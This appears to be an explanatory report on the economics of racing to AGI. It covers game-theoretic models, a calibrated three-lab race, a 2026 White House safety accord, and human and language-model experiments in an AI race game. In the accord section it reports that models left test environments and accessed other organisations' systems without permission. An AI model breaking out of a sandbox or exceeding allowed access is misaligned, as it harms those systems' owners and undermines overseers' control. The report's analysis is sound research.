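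No court could collect the penalty after the end of civilisation, so the revised version has the leader deposit the money beforehand. The leader loses the deposit if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The revised version acknowledges that no company or country could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. But the deposit can be much smaller than the penalty, because the leader is certain to lose it for deploying without a certificate and would probably never pay the penalty. In the example, if AGI is worth 1,000, any deposit above 700 is enough. The deposit has to grow with the value of AGI, however, and a player who expects AGI to be worth hundreds of trillions of dollars would forfeit almost any sum.

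Sharing the prize works on the other part of the comparison. The next table keeps the same numbers and changes only the follower's share.

| Follower's share | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|
| 0% | 700 |
| 20% | 380 |
| 40% | 60 |
| 45% | −20 |
| 50% | −100 |

Waiting becomes the better choice once the follower's share reaches about 44 percent. If second place were worth two thirds as much as first, as with Pepsi and Coca-Cola, the follower's share would be 40 percent, so leading would still be slightly better. The follower's share can also be too large, as in the patent race with equal rewards. At 50 percent, neither player wants to pay for deployment, even if AGI is perfectly safe.

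### Waiting to learn from a rival

A company may also delay deployment to see what happens to its competitor. Choi and colleagues model two firms that can each deploy an AI product now or test it first and deploy later. If a firm deploys an unsafe product, the product causes an accident, and the firm is liable for it and withdraws the product. A firm that deploys a safe product early keeps more than half the market when its rival enters.

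Suppose a safe product earns 100 in each period, an accident costs 450, and a product has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If both firms deploy, they split the profit and the liability. For simplicity, assume the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, and testing always reveals which. The table gives one firm's expected payoff over the two periods.

| Early firm's later market share | Both wait | Deploys alone | Both deploy | Waits while the rival deploys |
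|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
| 60% | 40 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| 70% | 40 | 46 | 35 | 24 |

Both firms are always better off if both wait than if both deploy. When deploying first secures 55 percent of the later market, both wait. At 70 percent, each firm does better by deploying whether or not its rival does, so both deploy and each ends up with 35 instead of 40. At 60 percent, a firm prefers to wait if its rival waits and to deploy if its rival deploys, so both waiting and both deploying are stable outcomes. Choi and colleagues call the outcome where both deploy a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out. In this case, assuring each firm that its rival will wait might be enough to prevent the race.

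Because real tests miss some problems, a firm can learn things from a rival's customers that it can't learn in its own laboratory. If the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, and going first secures 60 percent of the later market, a firm whose rival deploys will wait when the chance of an unsafe product is above 21 percent. It will then follow if nothing goes wrong. If each firm hopes the other will go first, they may deploy later than would be best for their combined profit.

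When firms use similar technology, each can learn more from its rival's accident, which is a reason to wait. But if one firm's product is safe, the other's is also more likely to be safe, so both are more likely to be competing later and an early start is worth more. When testing is good, the second effect is stronger, and similar technology makes a race to the bottom more likely.

A firm can learn from its rival's accident only if it survives, and in Tan's model the leader's catastrophe also kills the follower. The chance to learn from rivals can slow the deployment of systems whose failures are local, such as an agent that leaks customers' data, but it gives a lab no reason to let a rival go first with a system that might kill everyone.

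### How much the results depend on the assumptions

Much of the disagreement between the models comes from what they assume one competitor can achieve by being careful.

| Model | Whose carelessness is dangerous | What one careful competitor achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's | Less risk if it wins |
| Polborn | The most reckless developer's | Nothing, unless it was the most reckless |
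| Tan | The leader's | Nothing, because the rival deploys instead |
| Choi and colleagues | That of each firm that deploys | Less liability, and a chance to learn |

A lab far ahead of its rivals is closest to the case in the first row, because its own system is likely to determine the outcome. A lab that thinks its rivals are about to deploy something equally dangerous is in the position Tan describes. A lab could move between these positions within months as its lead changes.

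Most of these models assume a race with a single finish line, after which the winner has everything. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If it couldn't, enmity would be lower and the follower's share would be higher, both of which reduce the danger. Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Racing to Ruin* has no finish line. Firms earn profits throughout, and when the risk is high relative to those profits, each firm wants to stop if the others do.

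The models also assume that safety only puts a team at a disadvantage, although customers may prefer a careful lab and reliable AI systems may be more useful. The results are sensitive to this assumption. In the worked example with two teams and a 50 percent chance of disaster, if a given amount of safety reduced a team's score by only half as much, the teams would choose full safety and the risk would disappear. Research that reduces the competitive disadvantage of safety could therefore do as much good as an agreement to slow down, at least where the remaining disadvantage is small.

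Finally, the competitors in Armstrong and colleagues' model know exactly how dangerous each choice is, while real labs have to guess. Tan cites Amodei's and Musk's estimates of about a 20 percent chance of catastrophic failure, and a survey in which the typical AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. If AGI is worth 1,000 and a catastrophe means a loss of 10,000, a leader who believes the risk is 20 percent expects to lose 1,300 by deploying, while one who believes it is 5 percent expects to gain 350.

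Disagreements about the risk make a race more dangerous even if the labs are right on average. A lab that underestimates the risk will take fewer precautions, so it is more likely to finish first. In Polborn's model, the developer most willing to risk a catastrophe for the prize determines how much risk everyone takes, because the others loosen their own restrictions to keep up.

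## A calibrated race between three labs and the White House accord

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models such a race and estimates how long it would last. Three labs choose how fast to work during a *takeoff period*, which begins with an AI model that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. When each lab acts in its own interest, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. A *common rule* that limits the speed of all three labs would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the probability to 6 percent.

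The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model calculates how much slower the labs would go under a common rule, and how much of the difference comes from the prize.

### How research, knowledge and danger interact

Each lab's compute doubles every six months, whatever the lab does. At racing speed, a lab puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Progress depends on how much compute goes into capability research and on how good the models already are, because the models help with the research. By the end of the period, the same amount of compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. A racing lab therefore takes about 15 months to get halfway up Gan's capability scale and only three more to reach the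 top.

Research compute has diminishing returns, so four times as much only doubles the pace. If a lab halves the share of its compute used for research from 50 to 25 percent, it finishes only 4.1 months later, in 22.1 months instead of 18.

Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. A year of it at the usual level cuts the hazard of a model of any given capability by 64 percent. Part of the hazard comes from using powerful models and accumulates over time. The rest comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows, and accumulates with each advance in capability. Gan assumes that the two parts are equal at racing speed and that three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months.

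With a delay, the labs therefore know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer exposed to dangerous models. If all three racing labs took a month longer, the extra knowledge would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 10.8 percent of its former level, and the extra exposure would lower it by about 2.6 percent. Gan calls the net gain, 8.3 percent after rounding, the *value of a month*.

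In the main case, this value shrinks as the labs slow down, so at some point another month of delay is no longer worthwhile. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add exposure, and even under a common rule the labs would go as fast as they could.

### The hurdle for one more month of delay

Gan's labs maximise the simple payoff, discounted by 0.25 percent for every month they take, or about 3 percent a year. *Contest sensitivity* measures how strongly a lab's chance of winning the prize depends on when it finishes compared with the others. At zero, all three labs would have the same chance whenever they finished. Gan sets the sensitivity at 0.075 per month, which produces the 2.5-fold gain in odds from a one-year lead. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of the prize, up from a third if all three are level.

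Under a common rule the labs move together, so delay doesn't change any lab's chance of winning. The only loss from another month of delay is the 0.25 percent discount, so the rule should keep slowing the labs until the benefit of another month has fallen to 0.25 percent.

A lab racing for itself needs a much better reason to wait. Suppose its stand-alone value is 100 and the prize is 300, the ratio in Gan's main case. With a one-third chance of winning, the lab's expected value is 200 (100 plus a third of 300). Arriving a month earlier raises its chance of winning by about 1.67 percentage points, which is worth 5, or 2.5 percent of the expected value. It also avoids a month's discounting of 0.25 percent, so the total gain is 2.75 percent.

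By speeding up alone, the lab adds only a third of the danger that all three would add by speeding up together. It therefore hurries as long as a third of the value of a month is less than 2.75 percent, which means as long as the value of a month is less than 8.25 percent. In general,

$$\text{racing hurdle} = N r + \kappa (N-1)\pi$$

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the contest sensitivity and *π* the prize's share of the final value of the whole industry. With three labs whose stand-alone values add up to 300 and a prize of 300, that share is 50 percent. Gan divides the hurdle into three parts:

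| Part of the hurdle | Percent a month |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 |
| Risk passed to the other labs | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | 7.5 |
| Total for a racing lab | 8.3 |

The second part exists because a racing lab ignores the losses a shared catastrophe would impose on the other two. A common rule includes all three labs' losses, so its hurdle has only the first part, and a racing lab's hurdle is 33 times as high.

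### How much slower a common rule would be

The next table gives the speeds at which the value of a month meets the hurdle. In the second row, Gan's labs still choose for themselves, but the prize goes to one of them at random.

| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
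| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The labs themselves would gain from the common rule. Their chance of surviving to collect a payoff would rise from 25 to 94 percent, while the longer wait would reduce the payoff's value by about 12 percent. Each lab's expected payoff would therefore be about 3.3 times what it is in the race.

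If compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow about 2,900-fold in 69 months, and 0.06 percent of it would then be more than all the compute the lab had at the beginning. So a share that small is not the complete halt it appears to be. It is doubtful that anyone would pay for that growth while AI models improved so slowly, and Gan lists the assumption of steady compute growth among the limitations of the calibrated model.

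The discount rate is also low for such a risky business. At 9 percent a year, the hurdle under a common rule would be 0.75 percent a month, the same as for labs whose prize is a lottery. The best common speed would then take 55 months and leave a 12 percent risk, which is still far from the outcome of the race.

In this model, each lab races harder when there are more labs, because it has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller part of the total risk. The table is based on the assumption that the danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs.

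### What happens when the prize grows

Gan tests the size of the prize directly by changing it while holding contest sensitivity at 0.075.

| Prize's share of the industry's final value | Prize compared with one lab's stand-alone value | Racing hurdle (percent a month) | Compute for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Equal | 4.5 | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 3 times | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
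| 75% | 9 times | 12 | 95% | 81% |

When the prize grows from one to three times a lab's stand-alone value, research compute increases sixfold and the probability of catastrophe rises by 26 percentage points. Tripling the prize again adds only 6 points. By then the labs have moved all the compute they can from customers to research, and only the 5 percent reserved for safety is left to move.

As in the simple payoff, only the prize relative to the stand-alone value matters. If a losing lab were worth two thirds as much as the winner, as PepsiCo is compared with Coca-Cola, the hurdle would be 2.9 percent and the probability of catastrophe a little over 33 percent. If it were worth a twentieth as much, as Lyft is compared with Uber, the labs would race at full speed with a probability of 81 percent.

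The prize and contest sensitivity affect the hurdle only through their product. Halving the contest's sensitivity therefore lowers the probability to 49 percent, just as halving the prize's share does. A policy that made it easier for customers to switch to a later model could slow the race as much as one that taxed the winner. For the same reason, an observer can't tell from a lab's speed whether it expects a huge prize or thinks a lead is decisive.

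### How much of the race the prize explains

The contest's 7.5 percent is a remainder. At the speed Gan assumes for racing labs, the value of a month is 8.3 percent. Discounting and the risk passed to others explain only 0.75 percentage points of that, and the rest is attributed to the contest. If labs also hurry for some other reason, such as national rivalry or a belief that the danger is small, the 7.5 percent includes that reason's effect. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to motivate labs to explain such a fast race at such a high risk, but not that the prize is why they race.

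The contest's share of the extra risk also depends on which cause is removed first. Racing adds 69 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. Removing the contest first, by turning the prize into a lottery, eliminates 63 of them, or 91 percent. When Gan instead starts by making each lab count all the danger its research creates, the probability falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The results differ because each cause makes the other worse. A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs the value of a month to be three times as high before it will wait, so a contest gain of 2.5 percent adds 7.5 to that threshold. Neither order is the correct one, and the contest's share averages 65 percent across the two.

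The assumed risk of catastrophe matters even more. Gan repeats the calculation for a race with a 25 percent risk, refitting contest sensitivity so that the labs still put half their compute into capability research.

| | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Racing hurdle (percent a month) | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Contest's part of the gap, removed first | 91% | 69% |
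| Contest's part of the gap, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

When the danger is lower, the labs gain less by delaying, so even weak competition keeps them racing. For racing to remain worthwhile, a year's head start would have to multiply a lab's odds of winning by only about 1.12, instead of 2.5.

If the risk at racing speed is below about 12 percent, the contest for the prize isn't needed to explain why labs hurry. At a risk of 10 percent, a month is worth 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent that comes from discounting and from risk passed to others. Labs would then put more than half their compute into capability research even if the prize were a lottery. In surveys, AI researchers typically put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the risk for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than this, and treats 25 percent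 as a cautious lower estimate.

The length of the takeoff also matters. If it lasted less than about 13 months at full speed, no level of contest sensitivity would lead the labs to settle on putting half their compute into capability research. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each month of exposure is more dangerous and waiting is worth less. With contest sensitivity still at 0.075 and a full-speed takeoff of 12 months, the labs put 95 percent of their compute into capability research.

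Gan also fixes safety research at 5 percent of compute. The labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers, so if they could choose, they would move compute from customers to safety research. Because the share is fixed, the model can show how a larger prize affects speed but not how it affects a safety budget.

### One careful lab

A lab that slows down alone achieves only part of what a common rule would. Gan compares the two at several speeds:

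| Compute for capability research at the careful lab | Rivals' response | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three slow | Part of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, the careful lab has almost no chance of winning the prize, so each of its two rivals has a nearly even chance. Because the rivals now have more to lose, they slow from 50 to 35 percent. If the prize were less than three times a lab's stand-alone value, though, a small cut by one lab would instead lead its rivals to speed up.

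The careful lab also takes a loss, and most of the benefits go to its rivals. Its chance of winning falls from a third to about 1 percent. Everyone is more likely to survive, but the lab's payoff is still about a fifth lower than in the race, while each rival's payoff more than doubles. A lab that cared only about its own payoff would not make this choice, however much it feared a catastrophe.

A voluntary promise by all three labs has the same weakness. At the common speed, the value of a month is 0.25 percent, far below the 8.3 percent a racing lab needs before it will wait, so each lab would gain by breaking the promise.

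### Publishing every finding at once

Gan finds one other way to slow the labs to the common speed. If all three published their capability findings immediately and in full, they would work from the same knowledge and reach each level of capability on the same day. Research would then no longer improve a lab's chance of winning.

Publication also makes each lab take the whole danger into account. A lab's extra research now brings arrival forward for all three labs and raises the shared danger in the same proportion. Each lab is in effect choosing a speed for the industry, so it weighs the full value of a month against its own 0.25 percent discount, which is the same trade-off as under a common rule. The average research share falls to 0.06 percent. If the prize became a lottery but the labs kept their findings private, the share would fall only to 0.33 percent, because each lab would still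 ignore the danger to the others.

In Gan's model, open research removes labs' private reward, and this matters more than the usual objection that it speeds up everyone who reads it. The result depends on labs publishing everything promptly. A lab that releases its findings six months late has a six-month head start, which brings back part of the contest, and findings it never publishes also give it a private reason to hurry. Publication also helps foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out, so a publication rule limited to American labs would need some way to keep the findings from spreading abroad.

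The result also does not show that labs would choose to publish. The first lab to withhold a useful finding would gain an advantage over the others. To prevent this, someone would have to detect and punish withholding, and hidden research is harder to observe than published research.

### What the companies signed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence", the term he had adopted for AI.

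The two-page accord describes four layers of checks on the most advanced models. First, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It should also make sure its models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes what they find.

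The language about hacking followed several incidents at the companies that signed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models left a test environment, reached the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models got beyond their intended limits.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Its signatories write that they are committed to its steps and that it may make sense to turn them into law over time. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president also favoured working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as telling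 companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

Gan objects that the accord does not address speed. A lab that complies with all four layers can still put as much compute as it likes into capability research, and arriving a month earlier improves its chance of winning by as much as before. Its hurdle therefore stays at 8.3 percent. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this, because each lab could still choose its speed.

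Audits could still make labs put more effort into safety. Gan estimates how much that might help by raising every lab's safety share:

| Compute for safety research | Racing labs' compute for capability research | Risk in a race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

When safety research makes development less dangerous, the labs speed up. They also speed up if audits help researchers learn more from the same compute. If safety research became a quarter more productive and the labs kept their old speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. A common rule with the original 5 percent for safety does far better than a race with five times that share.

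### What audits could still achieve

The improvement in the last row of the table is still large. A fall in risk from 75 to 54 percent raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 to 46 percent, and few safety measures could achieve as much. But the accord sets no minimum for safety spending, so it does not require a lab to raise that spending from 5 to 25 percent.

A good audit might also correct a lab's mistaken estimate of the risk. The model can't represent this because Gan's labs, like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, know the true risk. A real lab may believe the risk is 10 percent when it is 75 percent. It would then think a month of delay was worth 0.63 percent when it was worth 8.3 percent. Correcting the mistake would give the lab more reason to slow down, even though its reward for speed was the same. How much it slowed would depend on the contest. If the prize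 were a lottery, a lab that learned the true risk would almost stop. With contest sensitivity at 0.075, it would still put half its compute into capability research.

The duty to fix problems might slow labs more directly. If a board committee held back a new model until engineers had repaired a fault that the auditors found, the audit would slow that lab. If every company's board did this, the accord would begin to resemble a common rule. But the accord does not require this delay, and a board that insisted on it alone would, like the careful lab, give most of the benefit to its rivals.

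Some of the dangers the accord covers, such as a model breaking into another company's computers, are also small enough for liability to matter. Monitoring that catches such a fault early saves the lab money, so the lab has a reason to monitor properly even in a race.

Zuckerberg gave a commercial reason for the audits. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that he wanted the public and the companies' customers to trust that the technology works as intended. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, and customers can't easily reward a company for a good audit if they don't see the results.

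Zuckerberg also described the accord as a start that the whole industry could accept. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) notes that they left room for later legislation. A limit on research speed would need inspectors who could see how each lab uses its chips, and outside auditors with enough access might do that job. The limit would also need legal permission. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in October that even the regular meetings might raise antitrust concerns, and an agreement among competitors to slow their research would probably face closer scrutiny.

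## Experiments in which people and language models play an AI race

The labs in Gan's model know every risk and always choose the speed with the highest payoff. Real decision-makers may do neither, so researchers have started to study what people and AI models choose in a much simpler race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paired strangers online and paid them to run rival technology companies in a game.

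### How the game works

In each round, both players choose at the same time between a safe step, which moves their company forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moves it forward by 1.5. The unsafe step also pays more straight away:

| | Rival takes a safe step | Rival takes an unsafe step |
|---|---|---|
| Safe step | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe step | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it has a 20 percent chance of ending, so nobody knows which round will be the last. The player in front at the end wins 100 units, and players who tie get 50 each.

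Unsafe steps carry no risk until the end of the race, when the winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the fraction of the winner's steps that were unsafe. If the maximum is 60 percent and half the winner's steps were unsafe, the chance is 30 percent. The loser faces no such risk and keeps its small earnings from the rounds.

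Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Participants received a flat £2 for about 20 minutes' work, plus a bonus of at most £5 from the race and a short gambling task. The prize of 100 units was worth £2.

### How players responded to risk

The researchers preregistered the experiment, meaning that they published their predictions before collecting data. They predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected unsafe choices to depend on each player's taste for risk, which they measured beforehand by having players choose among six coin-flip gambles. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, about 56 percent of steps were unsafe at both levels of risk, and players' choice of gamble barely predicted their unsafe choices.

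The researchers then departed from their plan by adding a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. These players took unsafe steps 64 percent of the time, significantly more than the others. But this group played months later, and 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. When the analysis controls for nationality and other personal differences, the gap between the groups is no longer statistically significant.

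Players who closely followed the payoffs would have reacted much more strongly to the change in risk. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. Its main version predicts that players will almost always take unsafe steps at maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent, and almost never at 90 percent. To match what people did, the researchers had to add a lot of random behaviour. If executives react just as weakly to a change in risk, an audit that corrects a lab's estimate of the danger will slow the lab less than Gan's model implies.

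### Following a rival and falling behind

After both predictions were refuted, the researchers looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to do what their rival had just done. A player's odds of taking an unsafe step were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe step as after a safe one. Part of this may reflect lasting differences between pairs, since two players who both like unsafe steps will seem to copy each other. In the preregistered analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, a rival's unsafe step raised the odds by only about a third for a player who had just stepped safely, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

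The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just taken safe steps, each step a player was behind the rival raised that player's odds of taking an unsafe step by about 34 percent. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's opening move. Among players who had just taken an unsafe step, the estimated effect is reversed, and those in front were more likely to take another.

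Under these payoffs, a trailing player has good reason to take unsafe steps. Suppose that after five rounds one player has taken only safe steps and is on 5, while the rival has taken two unsafe steps and is on 6. If the race continues and the rival takes only safe steps from then on, the trailing player needs two unsafe steps to draw level and a third to lead, after which safe steps are enough to stay in front. The table gives the player's expected earnings from the whole race.

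| Maximum risk | Safe steps to the end | One more safe step, then three unsafe | Three unsafe steps starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 68 | 82 |
| 60% | 9 | 59 | 71 |
| 90% | 9 | 54 | 64 |

Catching up is worth far more than staying safe, even at the highest risk. Waiting one round reduces expected earnings by about a sixth because the race may end first. If the rival takes only unsafe steps, the player can't catch up, but unsafe steps still earn 2 a round instead of 0.6, and a loser faces no setback. A player can therefore choose the unsafe step here without any special fear of losing. A 34 percent rise in the odds is small given how strong the incentive is.

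Patent race experiments give less support to the idea that laggards try harder. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players invested most when they were tied, less when they were ahead and least when they were behind. This is closer to the theoretical prediction that laggards give up. But when Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's patent race model, leaders did not invest more than followers who were only slightly behind.

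The difference probably arises because a laggard in a patent race saves money by investing less, whereas a laggard in the AI race game earns more by taking unsafe steps. A lab that is behind faces both incentives. It may give up if catching up requires a new data centre, but cutting a month of safety tests saves money and time.

### When language models play

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and several were small, cheap versions.

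| Player | Unsafe steps in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

The models responded to risk very differently, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 took unsafe steps almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Between 12 and 15 percent of GPT-5-nano's steps were unsafe, whatever the risk. Gemini 3 Flash's share of unsafe steps fell from 100 percent at the lowest risk to 54 percent at the highest.

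Each model's players also behaved much more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues used software to sort the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of just two. Some of that difference is expected because the comparison had 340 people but only 60 players for each model, all given the same instructions.

When the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of unsafe steps rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In races with three to five players and no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano took unsafe steps 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it led. With a risk-loving executive, it instead took more unsafe steps when it led, though this may be because players get in front by taking unsafe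 steps.

These differences would matter if labs asked models whether to speed up. A lab could get opposite advice by choosing another model, or by describing itself as bold in the question. If several labs relied on the same model, they might all speed up where human advisers would have disagreed with one another. A shared model that favoured caution could instead help them all slow down.

The seven models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their full comprehension test only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven may well do better, but their choices in the game are weak evidence of what they would advise a real lab, because a lab would give them far more information.

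### Experiments that change the prize

Both studies keep the prize at 100, so neither tests whether a larger prize leads players to take more risk. Multiplying the prize by ten would not be a good test either, because it can leave the incentive to take risks almost unchanged. For example, a player might have to choose one kind of step for a nine-round race against a rival who always steps safely. Safe steps lead to a tie and earn 59 in total, while unsafe steps lead to a win and earn 121.6 unless there is a setback. Safe steps are the better choice once the maximum risk exceeds 51.5 percent. With a prize of 1,000, that threshold is 50.2 percent.

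The threshold hardly changes because players who suffer a setback lose little except the prize, as would a lab with almost no stand-alone value. To test the effect of prize size, an experiment would have to give players something else substantial to lose.

An older experiment on pay at work did separate the prize from the total amount at stake. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, put students in groups of one employer and three workers for 30 rounds. The worker with the highest output got the winner's pay, and the other two got the loser's. Workers could spend money on effort, which raised their own output, or on sabotage, which lowered both rivals' output. The employer chose the gap between the winner's and loser's pay, and whether the three workers' pay added up to 300 or 600.

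| Gap between winner's and loser's pay | Predicted sabotage (0 to 50) | Estimated rise in sabotage compared with equal pay |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 96 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 144 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 192 | 16 | 8.2 |

Sabotage rose with the gap between the winner's and loser's pay, though only about half as steeply as theory predicted. Doubling the total pay while keeping the gap the same raised effort but left sabotage almost unchanged. In the simple payoff, the gap is the prize and the loser's pay is the stand-alone value. The results support the view that people do more harm to get ahead when the prize is larger, and that the total money on offer matters less.

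These findings on sabotage don't show whether a larger stand-alone value makes people more careful. Sabotage never endangered the loser's pay, whereas a catastrophe would destroy a lab's stand-alone value. The employers also chose the pay schemes, so groups with large pay gaps may have differed from the others in ways that affected sabotage.

In another version of the experiment, the four players could message each other. Sabotage fell, and employers chose equal pay in 60 percent of rounds, up from 29 percent. The players had in effect agreed to remove the prize. But the messages no longer affected effort or sabotage in the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect.

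Experiments with other contests have found similar results. In *Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2016), players could pay to make their results more variable, and they invested heavily in this when the winner took all. In *Honesty in tournaments* (Conrads, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2014), pairs of players reported their own die rolls, and they were more honest when the gap between the prizes was small.

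People in contests also take unprofitable risks. In the most competitive contest in *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015), fewer than 10 percent of players began with the best strategy, which was to take no risk. Players took less risk when there were fewer contestants. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2023) reanalyses 30 experiments in which players spend money to improve their chance of a prize. In theory, spending should be proportional to the prize, so two players should each spend 25 to win 100 and 250 to win 1,000. Players tend to spend more than this, and the excess grows by about 20 percent of the predicted amount with each additional contestant.

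### From a £2 prize to a shared catastrophe

A participant who suffered a setback in the AI race game still received the flat fee. Someone deciding for a lab could lose a company or, in a catastrophe, their life. People might be much more careful with such stakes, or they might be more afraid of losing the race. Unlike participants, labs also have boards, staff and months to think, and they don't know the exact risk of each step. The size of the effects in the game is therefore a poor guide to what labs would do, though the tendency to respond to a rival's last move could plausibly carry over to labs.

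The private nature of the setback makes a more basic difference, because a player who loses the race does not risk a setback. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival takes only unsafe steps. A player then does better by letting the rival win. A player who also takes only unsafe steps ties for first place and can expect to earn 6.8, while one who takes a safe step at the start and unsafe steps afterwards stays half a step behind, avoids any setback and earns 16.6.

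Suppose instead that a single disaster, with the same 90 percent chance, would wipe out both players' earnings. A player who ties still expects 6.8, but one who stays behind now expects only 1.7. Staying behind no longer protects a player, so keeping up is the better choice, as in Tan's model. People who dislike harming others might still take fewer unsafe steps if a setback also hurt their rival. Neither experiment can show which effect would be stronger.

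## OpenAI's profit cap and other ways to limit or share the prize

In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, workers sabotaged each other less when the winner's pay was closer to the loser's. A lab could try to get the same effect by limiting what its investors can earn. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, capped investors' profits in 2019 when it set up a company to raise money. It removed the cap in October 2025.

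### What OpenAI told its first investors

OpenAI (2019) announced that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and would raise the money through a "capped-profit" company controlled by its nonprofit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected later ones to accept lower multiples. Employees' returns were also capped. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, and OpenAI expected that to be most of the money if it succeeded.

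OpenAI's investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to its Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), written by OpenAI's lawyers, adds that investors knew the company had no obligation to make a profit, might never make one, and could put all its cash back into research. Board members with a financial stake could not vote on payouts or on other matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

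### What a cap changes

Suppose an investor has a $1 billion stake with returns capped at 100 times that amount, and the company issues no new shares. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Company becomes worth | Investor gets without a cap | Investor gets with the cap | Nonprofit gets from this stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times as much | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 200 times as much | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

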